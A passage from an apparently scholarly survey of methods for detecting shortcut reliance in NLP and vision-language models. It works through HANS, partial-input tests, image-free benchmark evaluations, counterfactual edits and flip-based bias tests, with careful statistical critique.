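In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) compare how much each word matters to one model on two datasets. They expect "good" and "terrible" to matter to a sentiment classifier on any kind of review, but "Spielberg" to matter only on film reviews. They score each word's importance in each dataset, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and take the difference between the two. Words that matter much more in one dataset than in the other are treated as suspected shortcuts. The importance scores come from BERT's attention weights, so the published method needs access to the model's internals, although other attribution methods could be used instead.

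A word can also matter in only one collection because it really does indicate quality there. "Delicious" is a fair reason to call a restaurant review positive, but it rarely appears in film reviews. To remove such words, Wang and colleagues replace each suspected shortcut word with synonyms and keep it only if the model's accuracy changes enough. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

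There was no record of the model's true shortcuts to check against, so three crowd workers looked at sample sentences and judged whether each word determined the sentiment. If a word did not, it counted as a true shortcut. Among the top 50 words for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the share that counted as shortcuts was 2% when the words were ranked by importance alone, 4% after the comparison of datasets and 32% after the synonym check. For restaurant reviews, the share rose from 18% to 30% and then 56%. For reviews of kitchen products, it was already 78% with importance alone and reached 100% after the comparison, largely because of brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

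These percentages measure whether a word is irrelevant in Eisenstein's sense. The workers never saw the model, so they could not judge whether it used the word. The evidence that it did comes from the attention scores and the synonym check. When Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed words and retrained, accuracy on other kinds of review changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points, so the words had at most a small effect on how well the models transferred. The method did better on a task where the likely shortcuts were better known. The model had to tell surgeons from physicians using biographies that other researchers had skewed to encourage it to rely on gendered words. Six of the top ten suspects were on a list of 12 such words, and the top 50 contained nine of the 12.

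The comparison also assumes that the second dataset is free of the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when the datasets were collected in the same way. For example, crowd workers wrote both SNLI and MNLI under similar instructions, and "no" is among the five words most typical of contradictions in each. A model that relied on "no" would probably do so on both, and the word would then be classified as "genuine". The method works best for cues tied to a subject, such as directors and brands, and worst for cues that come from how people write examples for a task.

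### Failing a test built to defeat the shortcut

A more direct approach is to write new examples on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known set of such examples in NLI is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It targets three related rules. The broadest, lexical overlap, is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely of its words. The second limits this assumption to hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the third to those that are a complete grammatical unit within it. There was reason to suspect these rules because 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data support lexical overlap and only 261 contradict it.

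HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The rule gives the right answer in half of them, as when "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", and the wrong answer in the rest, as when "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of model, including BERT, on MNLI. All four were nearly always right on the examples where the rule works, but their accuracy on the others was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%.

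This contrast makes HANS stronger evidence than a plain drop in accuracy. If the sentences were merely hard, a model should make mistakes in both halves. Crowd workers found them harder than MNLI and averaged 76%, but they scored about the same in both halves, with 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. Almost all of the models' errors were in the direction that the suspected rules predict.

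Other explanations for these scores remain possible. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the set has no low-overlap examples for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" to short, artificial sentences about doctors and lawyers for some unrelated reason would get the same scores. BERT must also have used something besides overlap at least some of the time, because its results were less uniform than a strict overlap rule would make them. It scored 0% when subject and object swapped places, but 39% on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor".

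A model might also fail because it cannot represent the grammar. This seems unlikely for swapped subjects and objects, because BERT does well on separate tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects and objects apart. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) also reports that adding a few training examples of one construction made BERT more sensitive to syntax in general, which suggests that BERT could already represent the syntax but had not learned to use it for inference. BERT's representations of some other constructions may be too weak, according to the paper.

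*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) uses this kind of retraining as a diagnostic. The investigator trains the model a little further on examples from the challenge set, then retests it on both the challenge set and the original test set. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the challenge set, the weakness is in the model. If it gets worse on the original test set, the two sets conflict, perhaps because their labels follow different conventions. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of their models did very well on HANS, which suggests a gap in MNLI. But an investigator with only black-box access cannot retrain the model, and success after retraining does not show which rule the model followed before.

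Larger models can still fail in this way. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that versions of LLaMA and Qwen trained on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the HANS examples where the rules fail, which is worse than guessing. The small training set may partly explain these scores, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would perform without that training.

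### The same training, different results

One trained model's score on HANS may not hold for another. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports 100 runs of training BERT on MNLI that differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy on the HANS examples where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer ranged from 5% to 55%, and on those that swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

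The models' ordinary accuracy did not show how they differed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work that sorted the models into one group that uses syntax with some success and another that behaves much as if word order did not matter. This division closely matched one based on the models' weights, so it probably reflects a difference in what they learned and not just noise in the test.

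Scores on HANS vary more than its size would suggest because its examples are built from templates. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several kinds of model ten times each and traced most of the instability on such sets to similarity between examples. When a model's prediction for one sentence from a template changes between training runs, its predictions for the others tend to change too. A thousand examples from one template therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones, and the sample sizes worked out earlier for random pairs would be far too small here.

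Zhou and colleagues also found that scores on the standard test sets were strongly correlated with each other during training (above 0.95), but predicted scores on many of the challenge sets poorly. A company that checks only its usual accuracy after retraining could unknowingly replace a model that gets two thirds of the swapped sentences right with one that gets none right.

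## Experiments that take away part of the input

McCoy and colleagues wrote new sentences for HANS to separate a shortcut from a sound rule. Partial-input tests serve the same purpose by withholding something that a proper answer requires. In NLI, nobody can tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without reading the premise, so a model that does well on hypotheses alone must be getting its answers some other way.

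### Hypotheses without premises

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this test on ten NLI datasets. They adapted a standard classifier of the time to read only the hypothesis and trained it separately on each dataset. On SNLI it got 69.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI the figures were about 55% and 35%. The classifier beat this baseline on six of the ten datasets, and on one of them it also beat the best published result for models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. On the other four it gave every hypothesis the same label.

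A classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone can get most answers right, which shows that a shortcut is available but not that a model trained with premises as well relies on it. The model that has both sentences may learn to use both, because the premise still helps. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa both ways on SNLI. Its accuracy was 0.70 with hypotheses alone and 0.91 with premises as well.

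They then checked whether the full model used the premise even where the hypothesis gave the answer away. They chose examples that the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became right. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts her in a green field. Srikanth and Rudinger moved her to the Sahara, which made the right answer entailment. They edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label, and 300 from a related task. A model that went by the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. On the SNLI edits, the full model's accuracy was:

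| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

The model clearly depends on the premise. Its average accuracy is 0.73, about the same as on the related task. Judging by the agreement score in the paper, a second annotator who did not know the intended labels agreed with roughly 85% of them, so some of the model's errors may be on debatable examples.

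Whether a model uses the premise may also depend on the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when they edited the premise to make a neutral hypothesis true. Perhaps the model still treated an added purpose or other detail in the hypothesis as a sign of "neutral" even after the premise had confirmed it. Their overall conclusion is more careful than their title. They call partial-input results "warning signs" that a model might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that it is.

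### Random premises

Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it with the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, described in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The test takes the pairs that a model has labelled entailment or contradiction and replaces each premise with one from a random example, five times per pair. Two unrelated sentences should count as neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The score is the percentage of answers that change.

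Replacing the premise with a random one at least keeps the input in its usual form. Deleting the premise would be simpler, but a model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs has had no training on hypotheses alone, so its answer might reflect the unusual input rather than how it treats ordinary pairs.

When the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis, the models changed between 97% and 100% of their answers on RTE, a small NLI collection with two labels, but only between 46.9% and 81.8% on MNLI. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model answers questions about a passage, the scores were between 97.6% and 99.5%. Models trained on part of the input still beat the baseline by more than 30 points on the reading-comprehension collections. Strong partial-input results therefore occurred both on MNLI, where the models often kept their answers when the input changed, and on SQuAD, where they rarely did.

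Some of this variation comes from the data. Hypothesis-only models beat the most common label by 26 points on MNLI but by only about 10 on RTE, so there was less to exploit there. The test probably explains some of it too. On RTE it counts only predictions of entailment, and a random premise removes the word overlap that usually goes with entailment. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying purely on word overlap would do almost perfectly on their test and then fail HANS. On MNLI the test also counts contradictions, and a hypothesis containing "never" can look like a contradiction of any premise. In reading comprehension, the model copies its answer from the passage, and a random passage seldom contains the same words, so the answer can rarely stay the same.

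The test is also valid only if the random pairs are neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand from each collection. All the pairs from MNLI and RTE were neutral, but only 70% of those from SNLI were, so they dropped SNLI. Many SNLI captions describe men, women or dogs, and two captions about "a man" can easily contradict each other.

A model's attentiveness can change without showing up in its ordinary accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues retrained a T5 model with random premises added to its training data, its attentiveness score rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt made it more accurate but less attentive. It changed 92.9% of its MNLI answers with no examples in the prompt and 62.0% with three sets of them.

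### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran partial-input tests on models that take both images and text. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The models often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description.

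Asadi and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no vision on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, commented that after such a result "you know something is deeply wrong". Something is certainly wrong with the benchmark. Like the success of the hypothesis-only classifier, the result shows that a shortcut is available, but because this model had no vision, it doesn't show whether models that are given the images neglect them.

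The results for the four leading models are more relevant because they compare each model with itself, but the 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50%, two thirds of the accuracy of a model that scores 75%. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing would give 20%, and if we subtract that from both scores, the share kept falls to 57%. The models also differed, and by Asadi and colleagues' counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on MicroVQA and on two of the other benchmarks.

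Chance matters just as much for single questions. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models on MMStar, whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On 20.2% of the questions, the three models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. Degtiarev and colleagues then shuffled the no-image scores among the questions, which destroys any real connection between the two sets of scores, and the figure was still 17.0%. The difference of 3.2 points came mostly from mathematics and science. On more than half of the questions where the image made no difference, all three models were wrong both times. An investigator who has the model's answer probabilities can sometimes spot luck directly. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) gives an example in which a model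 answered correctly without an image, but its probabilities for the four options ranged only from 21% to 28%.

### What the two scores prove

The difference between the two accuracies gives the minimum share of answers that the input changed, apart from random variation between runs. If images raise GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA by 17.7 points, they must have changed at least 17.7% of its answers. A drop in accuracy also shows dependence, because a model that ignored the input would score the same with and without it. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models did worse with the video than without it on MM-AU, a benchmark of questions about videos of traffic accidents. One model's accuracy fell from 60.3% without the video to 50.9% with it, so the video changed at least 9% of its answers, more often for the worse than for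 the better.

No such minimum exists for how much a model ignores. When a model gives the same answer with and without the image, it may have ignored the image, or the text and the image may each have been enough, as in the either-cue program that judged film reviews. In *Mirage Probes*, a reply to Asadi and colleagues, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model used the image it was given. They looked at internal activations instead, and suggest that a model without an image may answer from the text alone, or may construct an image internally and answer from that. Their evidence is provisional, because they had to label the training examples for their detectors by comparing outputs, and they did not intervene on the activations.

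Training gives no guarantee either way. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images. They prove that the difference in training loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, and H measures how uncertain the answer is given what follows the bar. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. How often this happens depends on the subject. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points.

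### How the prompt presents the missing image

Asadi and colleagues removed the image but kept the instructions to answer "based on the microscopy image" and to select exactly one option. They then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

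The questions contained the same information both times, so the first set of scores cannot reflect only how much the text gives away. Asadi and colleagues think a model that behaves as if it had an image can exploit patterns it does not use when it is told to guess. This is possible, but the new instruction also asked the model to write down its reason, so the comparison changed two things. Either way, a benchmark designer who asks a model to guess in order to find questions that need no image will miss some of them.

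Refusals distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In the study by Degtiarev and colleagues, the scoring program could not read GPT-5 nano's answers to 10% of questions with the image and 67% without it. If unreadable answers count as errors, the image seems to help more than it does. The result also depends on what replaces the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports how often models chose an "unknown" option when the test offered one. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma never chose it without an image, but chose it for 9% of questions when the image was largely blacked out and for 78% when it was full of noise. An investigator who tried only one kind of removal could describe this model as reckless or as cautious, depending on which kind they tried.

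### What is left after cleaning a benchmark

To make benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues propose dropping every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% when only the remaining 240 questions were counted. This 46-point fall does not measure how much of its original score came from shortcuts.

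Removing the questions a model answers correctly without images would lower its score somewhat even if it used no shortcut. Suppose that the text of a five-option benchmark contains no clues, and that a model can read half of the images. It guesses on the rest, and makes the same guess with or without the image. It scores 60% with images and 20% without. If we drop the questions it got right without images, it scores 50% on those that remain, because we have removed its lucky guesses. Luck also inflates the number of questions removed. If three models guess independently, at least one of them would be right on about 49% of five-option questions.

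The published counts allow a rougher division of GPT-5.1's 46-point drop. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them. Even if the 641 include all 456, it answered at least 185 (32%) of the other 586 correctly with images. Dropping only the questions it had answered correctly without images would therefore have lowered its score to 32% at worst. At least 16 of the 46 points were lost because the cleaning also dropped questions that one of the Gemini models, but not GPT-5.1, had answered correctly without images. Those questions are no evidence that GPT-5.1 took a shortcut, and some of the other 30 points will be due to luck.

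A score of 15.4% is also below the 20% expected from random guessing. With 240 questions, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so it is only weak evidence that the remaining questions are misleading. Korkut and colleagues found better evidence when they cleaned two traffic benchmarks in the same way and tested a model that had not been used in the cleaning. Its accuracy with video fell from 45.5% to 23.5% on one and from 63.0% to 52.4% on the other. Without video, it scored five and three points below chance. The models evidently make the same wrong guesses as well as the same right ones. Cleaning removes questions where the text points to the right answer and keeps those where it points to a wrong one, so a model that sensibly weighs text and image together will do badly on the remaining questions.

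Cleaning also tends to leave in questions whose official answer is wrong, because models rarely give that answer with or without the image. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions in MMStar on which every readable answer chose the same option and the official answer was a different one. Some of these official answers may be mistakes, although models also tend to make the same errors. Asadi and colleagues themselves say that scores on a cleaned benchmark are useful only for comparing the models used to clean it.

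### Questions chosen by clinicians

People can choose the questions instead, so that the models' errors don't affect the selection. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 five-option questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* collection. Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer these questions without the image, and often the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%, so GPT-5 kept about 38% of its advantage over chance when the images were removed. GPT-4o got 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer.

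This result is less extreme than either the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report or the collapse on their cleaned benchmark. It also shows that the effect of removing images depends heavily on the questions. On questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86.6% to 82.9%. If the written case history is enough for a diagnosis, a doctor could also make it without the image, so we should not call it a shortcut when a model does the same.

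Gu and colleagues then looked for the cue behind the 37.7% by replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more options, reaching 20.0% when they had replaced all four. With images, it rose to 90.9%, presumably because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. The right answer was on the list throughout, so GPT-5 had not simply memorised the answers, unless it recognised each question by its set of options. The cue, whatever it was, lay largely in how the options related to one another.

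### Answers without questions

Multiple-choice options can reveal a lot about which answer is right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options, where random guessing would score 10%. On MMMU-Pro, one of the benchmarks in the study by Asadi and colleagues, it scored 51% without the question or the image.

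Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so prompting a model can badly underestimate what the options reveal. This happened with GoldenSwag, a set of questions selected from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, to reduce the number that models could answer from the options alone. Models prompted without the question did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues add that a model does not necessarily use such cues when it can see the question.

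A model that sees only the options may still be using more than a trivial cue. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the options without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a test of school science. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on superficial features, such as when one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. The written reasoning may not be what led to the answer, but a model could hardly reconstruct so many questions without some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

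How a model succeeds also affects what its success means for the benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, separates questions that contain a shortcut from all those that models can answer from the options alone. Compared with their usual accuracy, models did much better on the questions answerable from the options alone, but slightly worse on those with a shortcut.

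Balepur and colleagues tested one suspected cue by changing it. They hid a question asking which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options, which were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. This is only one question, but changing the cue showed what the model was relying on, which removing the question alone had not done.

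## Experiments that edit one feature of the input

Balepur and colleagues made a counterfactual edit when they replaced the car engine with a gas stove. They changed the option they suspected and left the other three alone. To find out whether a model depends on a cue in general, an investigator has to make such an edit on many inputs. If the model reports answer probabilities, each pair of inputs gives a shift:

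shift = p(y | edited input) − p(y | original input)

Here y is the answer that the suspected shortcut leads to, such as "contradiction" for "never". The average shift estimates how much the edit changes the model's output on inputs of that kind. If the model gives only answers, the investigator can report the flip rate, or count the flips towards y and away from y separately. The flip rate can be high even when flips in the two directions cancel out.

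### Cues written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to automate this experiment. GPT-4o read 5,000 NLI pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line, for example, returns true if the premise and the hypothesis share more than two words. Researchers can use the same line to measure how well the cue predicts each label, select inputs to edit, and check whether an edit has removed the cue. A full run on the NLI data cost about ten dollars. The method misses any shortcut that a line of code cannot express, such as reliance on topic or style.

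Before editing any inputs, the system screened each cue by comparing the model's errors on inputs with and without it. All ten NLI cues passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, changing five of the twenty screening results.

To make the edits, GPT-4o rewrote each pair so that the cue disappeared but the label stayed correct. The code had to return false for the new pair, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, had to arrive at the original label without knowing what it was. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed a cue if the edits lowered the average probability of its label by more than three percentage points and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level. This test compares the average shift with how much the shifts vary from pair to pair. Here are five of the ten cues,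 with average shifts that appear to be BERT's:

| Suspected cue | Label | Shift (points) | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | −15.0 | 106 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | −11.1 | 93 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | 421 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | −6.8 | 78 | yes | no |
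| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | −7.4 | 27 | no | no |

The experiment didn't confirm that the models use the last cue, which has the odds ratio of 10.01, but 27 pairs are too few to rule it out. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, assuming a 5% threshold. At the 1% threshold they used, the chance is about 15%. They also call RoBERTa "immune" to three cues that BERT uses, based on 47 to 78 pairs for each cue. The claim is most convincing for the fourth cue in the table, where RoBERTa's average shift was almost exactly zero.

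### What else the edits changed

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits. The original label still held in 45 of 50 NLI pairs and 49 of 50 comments from CivilComments. The five NLI failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". But if one edit in ten weakens a contradiction, and the model correctly lowers its probability of "contradiction" by 50 points in those cases, the average falls by five points, which passes the three-point threshold.

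RoBERTa received the same edited pairs as BERT and is more accurate, so a real change in meaning should have lowered its probabilities too. On the fourth cue, its probabilities hardly changed, so BERT's shift of 6.8 points there probably came from the wording.

An edit can also remove too little. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the original hypothesis uses "neither", "nor" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. GPT-4o's edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown", despite instructions not to swap in synonyms. The sentence is as negative as before, but the code that checks for negation returned false because "cannot" is not among the 21 negation words on the system's list. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", edits of this kind will make it seem less dependent on negation than it is.

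The same edit removed four of the ten suspected cues at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the shift. On CivilComments, all ten cues passed the test when edits could remove several together, with shifts on BERT from 24 to 67 points. Even frequent use of the word "you" showed a shift of about 40 points. When the edits had to remove one cue and keep the others, interjections no longer passed on BERT.

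### The dispute over sentiment words

The edits confirmed no shortcuts in film reviews. The average shift was 0.3 points for the five patterns tested in SST-2 and 0.7 points for the eight tested in IMDB, a collection of longer reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because words such as "worst" express the sentiment that the task measures, but Haraguchi and colleagues' scores flag such words as shortcuts.

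Their own results on toxic comments do not fit that explanation. "Idiot" and "stupid" are as relevant to toxicity as "worst" is to a bad review, but removing such words produced the largest shift, 67 points, in comments that were supposed to remain toxic. A model can depend too heavily on a word even if the word is relevant to the task.

The words that remain after the edits may explain the result better. Since a negative review must stay negative, "the worst film of the year, dull and badly acted" might become "a dull, badly acted film". A model that only counts negative words still has two to count. This is the problem of redundant cues again. It is worse here because long reviews contain many such words and because Ravuru and Srivastava measured shifts in probability, not log-odds.

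Passing their screen suggests that a model depends on a pattern to some extent. All eight IMDB patterns passed. For instance, BERT was more likely to call a positive review negative if the review contained words like "worst". This doesn't prove dependence, because such reviews may be mixed and hard to judge.

A better test would edit those reviews. The investigator could remove "worst" from a positive review that says "the worst I can say is that it ends too soon", keep the review's verdict the same, and check whether the model's answer becomes positive. At least on NLI, UNMASK edited only inputs whose label agreed with the cue. The null result shows that BERT rarely needs a particular sentiment word to classify a clearly positive or negative review. Haraguchi and colleagues' rule, "worst, therefore negative", is about whether the word is enough to decide the answer, and they tested a different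 model, so both results could be right.

### Repair as evidence

If a cue causes a model's errors, training the model not to use the cue should reduce those errors. Ravuru and Srivastava used their lines of code to sort training examples by cue and label, then retrained the models with several methods that weaken the link between cue and label. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

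These gains are only weak evidence about any particular cue, because each repair targeted all the confirmed cues together. A repair can also reduce errors that seem to come from a cue it did not target. With one repair method, BERT reached 63.8% on HANS using the confirmed cues and 60.5% using a list of ten single words chosen by PMI, although the 60.5% figure comes from one training run. A list of single words cannot describe overlap between two sentences, yet repairing those ten words raised accuracy from 10% to 40% on the examples where lexical overlap misleads the model.

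Repeating the edits after the repair tests more directly whether the model still depends on the cues. Several methods that retrain BERT on balanced groups reduced the average shift by about 60%. But one of them, which retrains only the final layer, did not improve robustness on HANS and lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points, so reducing dependence on the cues did not make the model more accurate.

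Limiting the repair to the confirmed cues also made little difference. On CivilComments, BERT's accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% with the nine cues that passed when removed one at a time, and to 70.7% with all ten. The difference of about one point is smaller than the variation between training runs.

An investigator who cannot retrain the model can still average its answers over edited inputs. Matton, Picard and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), using models that grade solutions to maths problems. Each problem came with a comment from a user, who said that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the test data, the users' opinions tended to be wrong.

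Without any special training, six open models had an average AUROC of 0.113. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. When Matton and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over the three possible opinions, the AUROC rose to 0.609. Because a fixed rule inserted the opinions and nothing else in the text changed, this rise is strong evidence that the models depended on the opinions. On a task of telling attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue, the same procedure raised the AUROC only from 0.762 to 0.792.

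The method assumes that a shortcut adds a constant to the log-odds of an answer:

log-odds from the model = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s)

λ(s) = ln [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

Here s is the value of the cue, and the probabilities are those in the training data. Suppose that 95% of attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of paralegals are women. For the label "attorney", λ is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for men and −2.94 for women, so swapping the gender should move the log-odds by 5.9. If the rest of a biography makes "attorney" 70% likely, the model will give 98% for a man and 11% for a woman. The average of the two is 54%, which no longer depends on gender but is lower than the correct 70%. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights still ranks the biographies correctly. The proof requires edits that preserve everything relevant to the label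 and produce text that could have appeared in the training data.

### Counting opposite flips

Many models report only a decision, so there is no probability to compare. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, using only the models' decisions and written reasoning. For each task, a language model read 30 applications, without seeing the tested model's responses, and suggested concepts that might influence the outcome. The researchers' system then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised a suggested concept and one that removed or reversed it.

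Arcuschin and colleagues define an unverbalized bias by two conditions. First, edits to the concept must flip decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, which tests whether the decisions depend on the concept. Second, the model must cite the concept as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips, which tests whether its stated reasons reveal that dependence. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

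They tested the first condition with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two decisions differ. If b pairs flip in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

In an invented example, a model judges 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions, one mentioning a minority religion and the other a majority religion. It approves only the minority version in 224 pairs, approves only the majority version in 131, and makes the same decision on both versions in the other 2,145. The effect is the difference in approval rates, (224 − 131)/2,500, or 0.037, and the test statistic is (224 − 131)²/(224 + 131), or 24.4. If each differing decision were equally likely to favour either version, a statistic this large would occur less than once in a million trials. Arcuschin and colleagues found an effect of this size in favour of minority religions when they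 tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 loan applications.

The same effect is less convincing when a model's predictions flip more often. With 547 flips in one direction and 454 in the other, the difference is still 93 pairs, but the statistic falls to 8.6. Chance would produce a value at least that large about three times in a thousand.

Passing at the 5% threshold may not be enough when an investigator tests many concepts, because some will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of concepts, so with 50 concepts, each must pass at 0.1%, which requires a statistic of at least 10.8. The first example passes and the second does not. Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction. They also set stricter thresholds for the early tests because they tested after each new batch of applications, and repeated testing makes a chance result more likely.

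The effects in hiring were about 3–5 percentage points, and those in the other two tasks ranged from 1.5 to 6. All 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured the group associated with a minority. These findings are not independent, because several concepts often test the same thing. For gender in hiring, some edits changed pronouns, others changed "Neil" to "Neila", and others added phrases like "male Director". Agreement between these edits is still useful, since they have little in common apart from gender.

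A third of the reported effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, which is odd for effects that had passed a stricter test. Perhaps the intervals were calculated without accounting for the pairing, which would make them too wide.

Arcuschin and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and their system detected 34 of 40 such biases. The check on the model's reasoning, rather than the count of flips, caused the six misses. But a bias that a model is explicitly told to follow may be much easier to detect than one it learned in training.

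### What rewording alone can do

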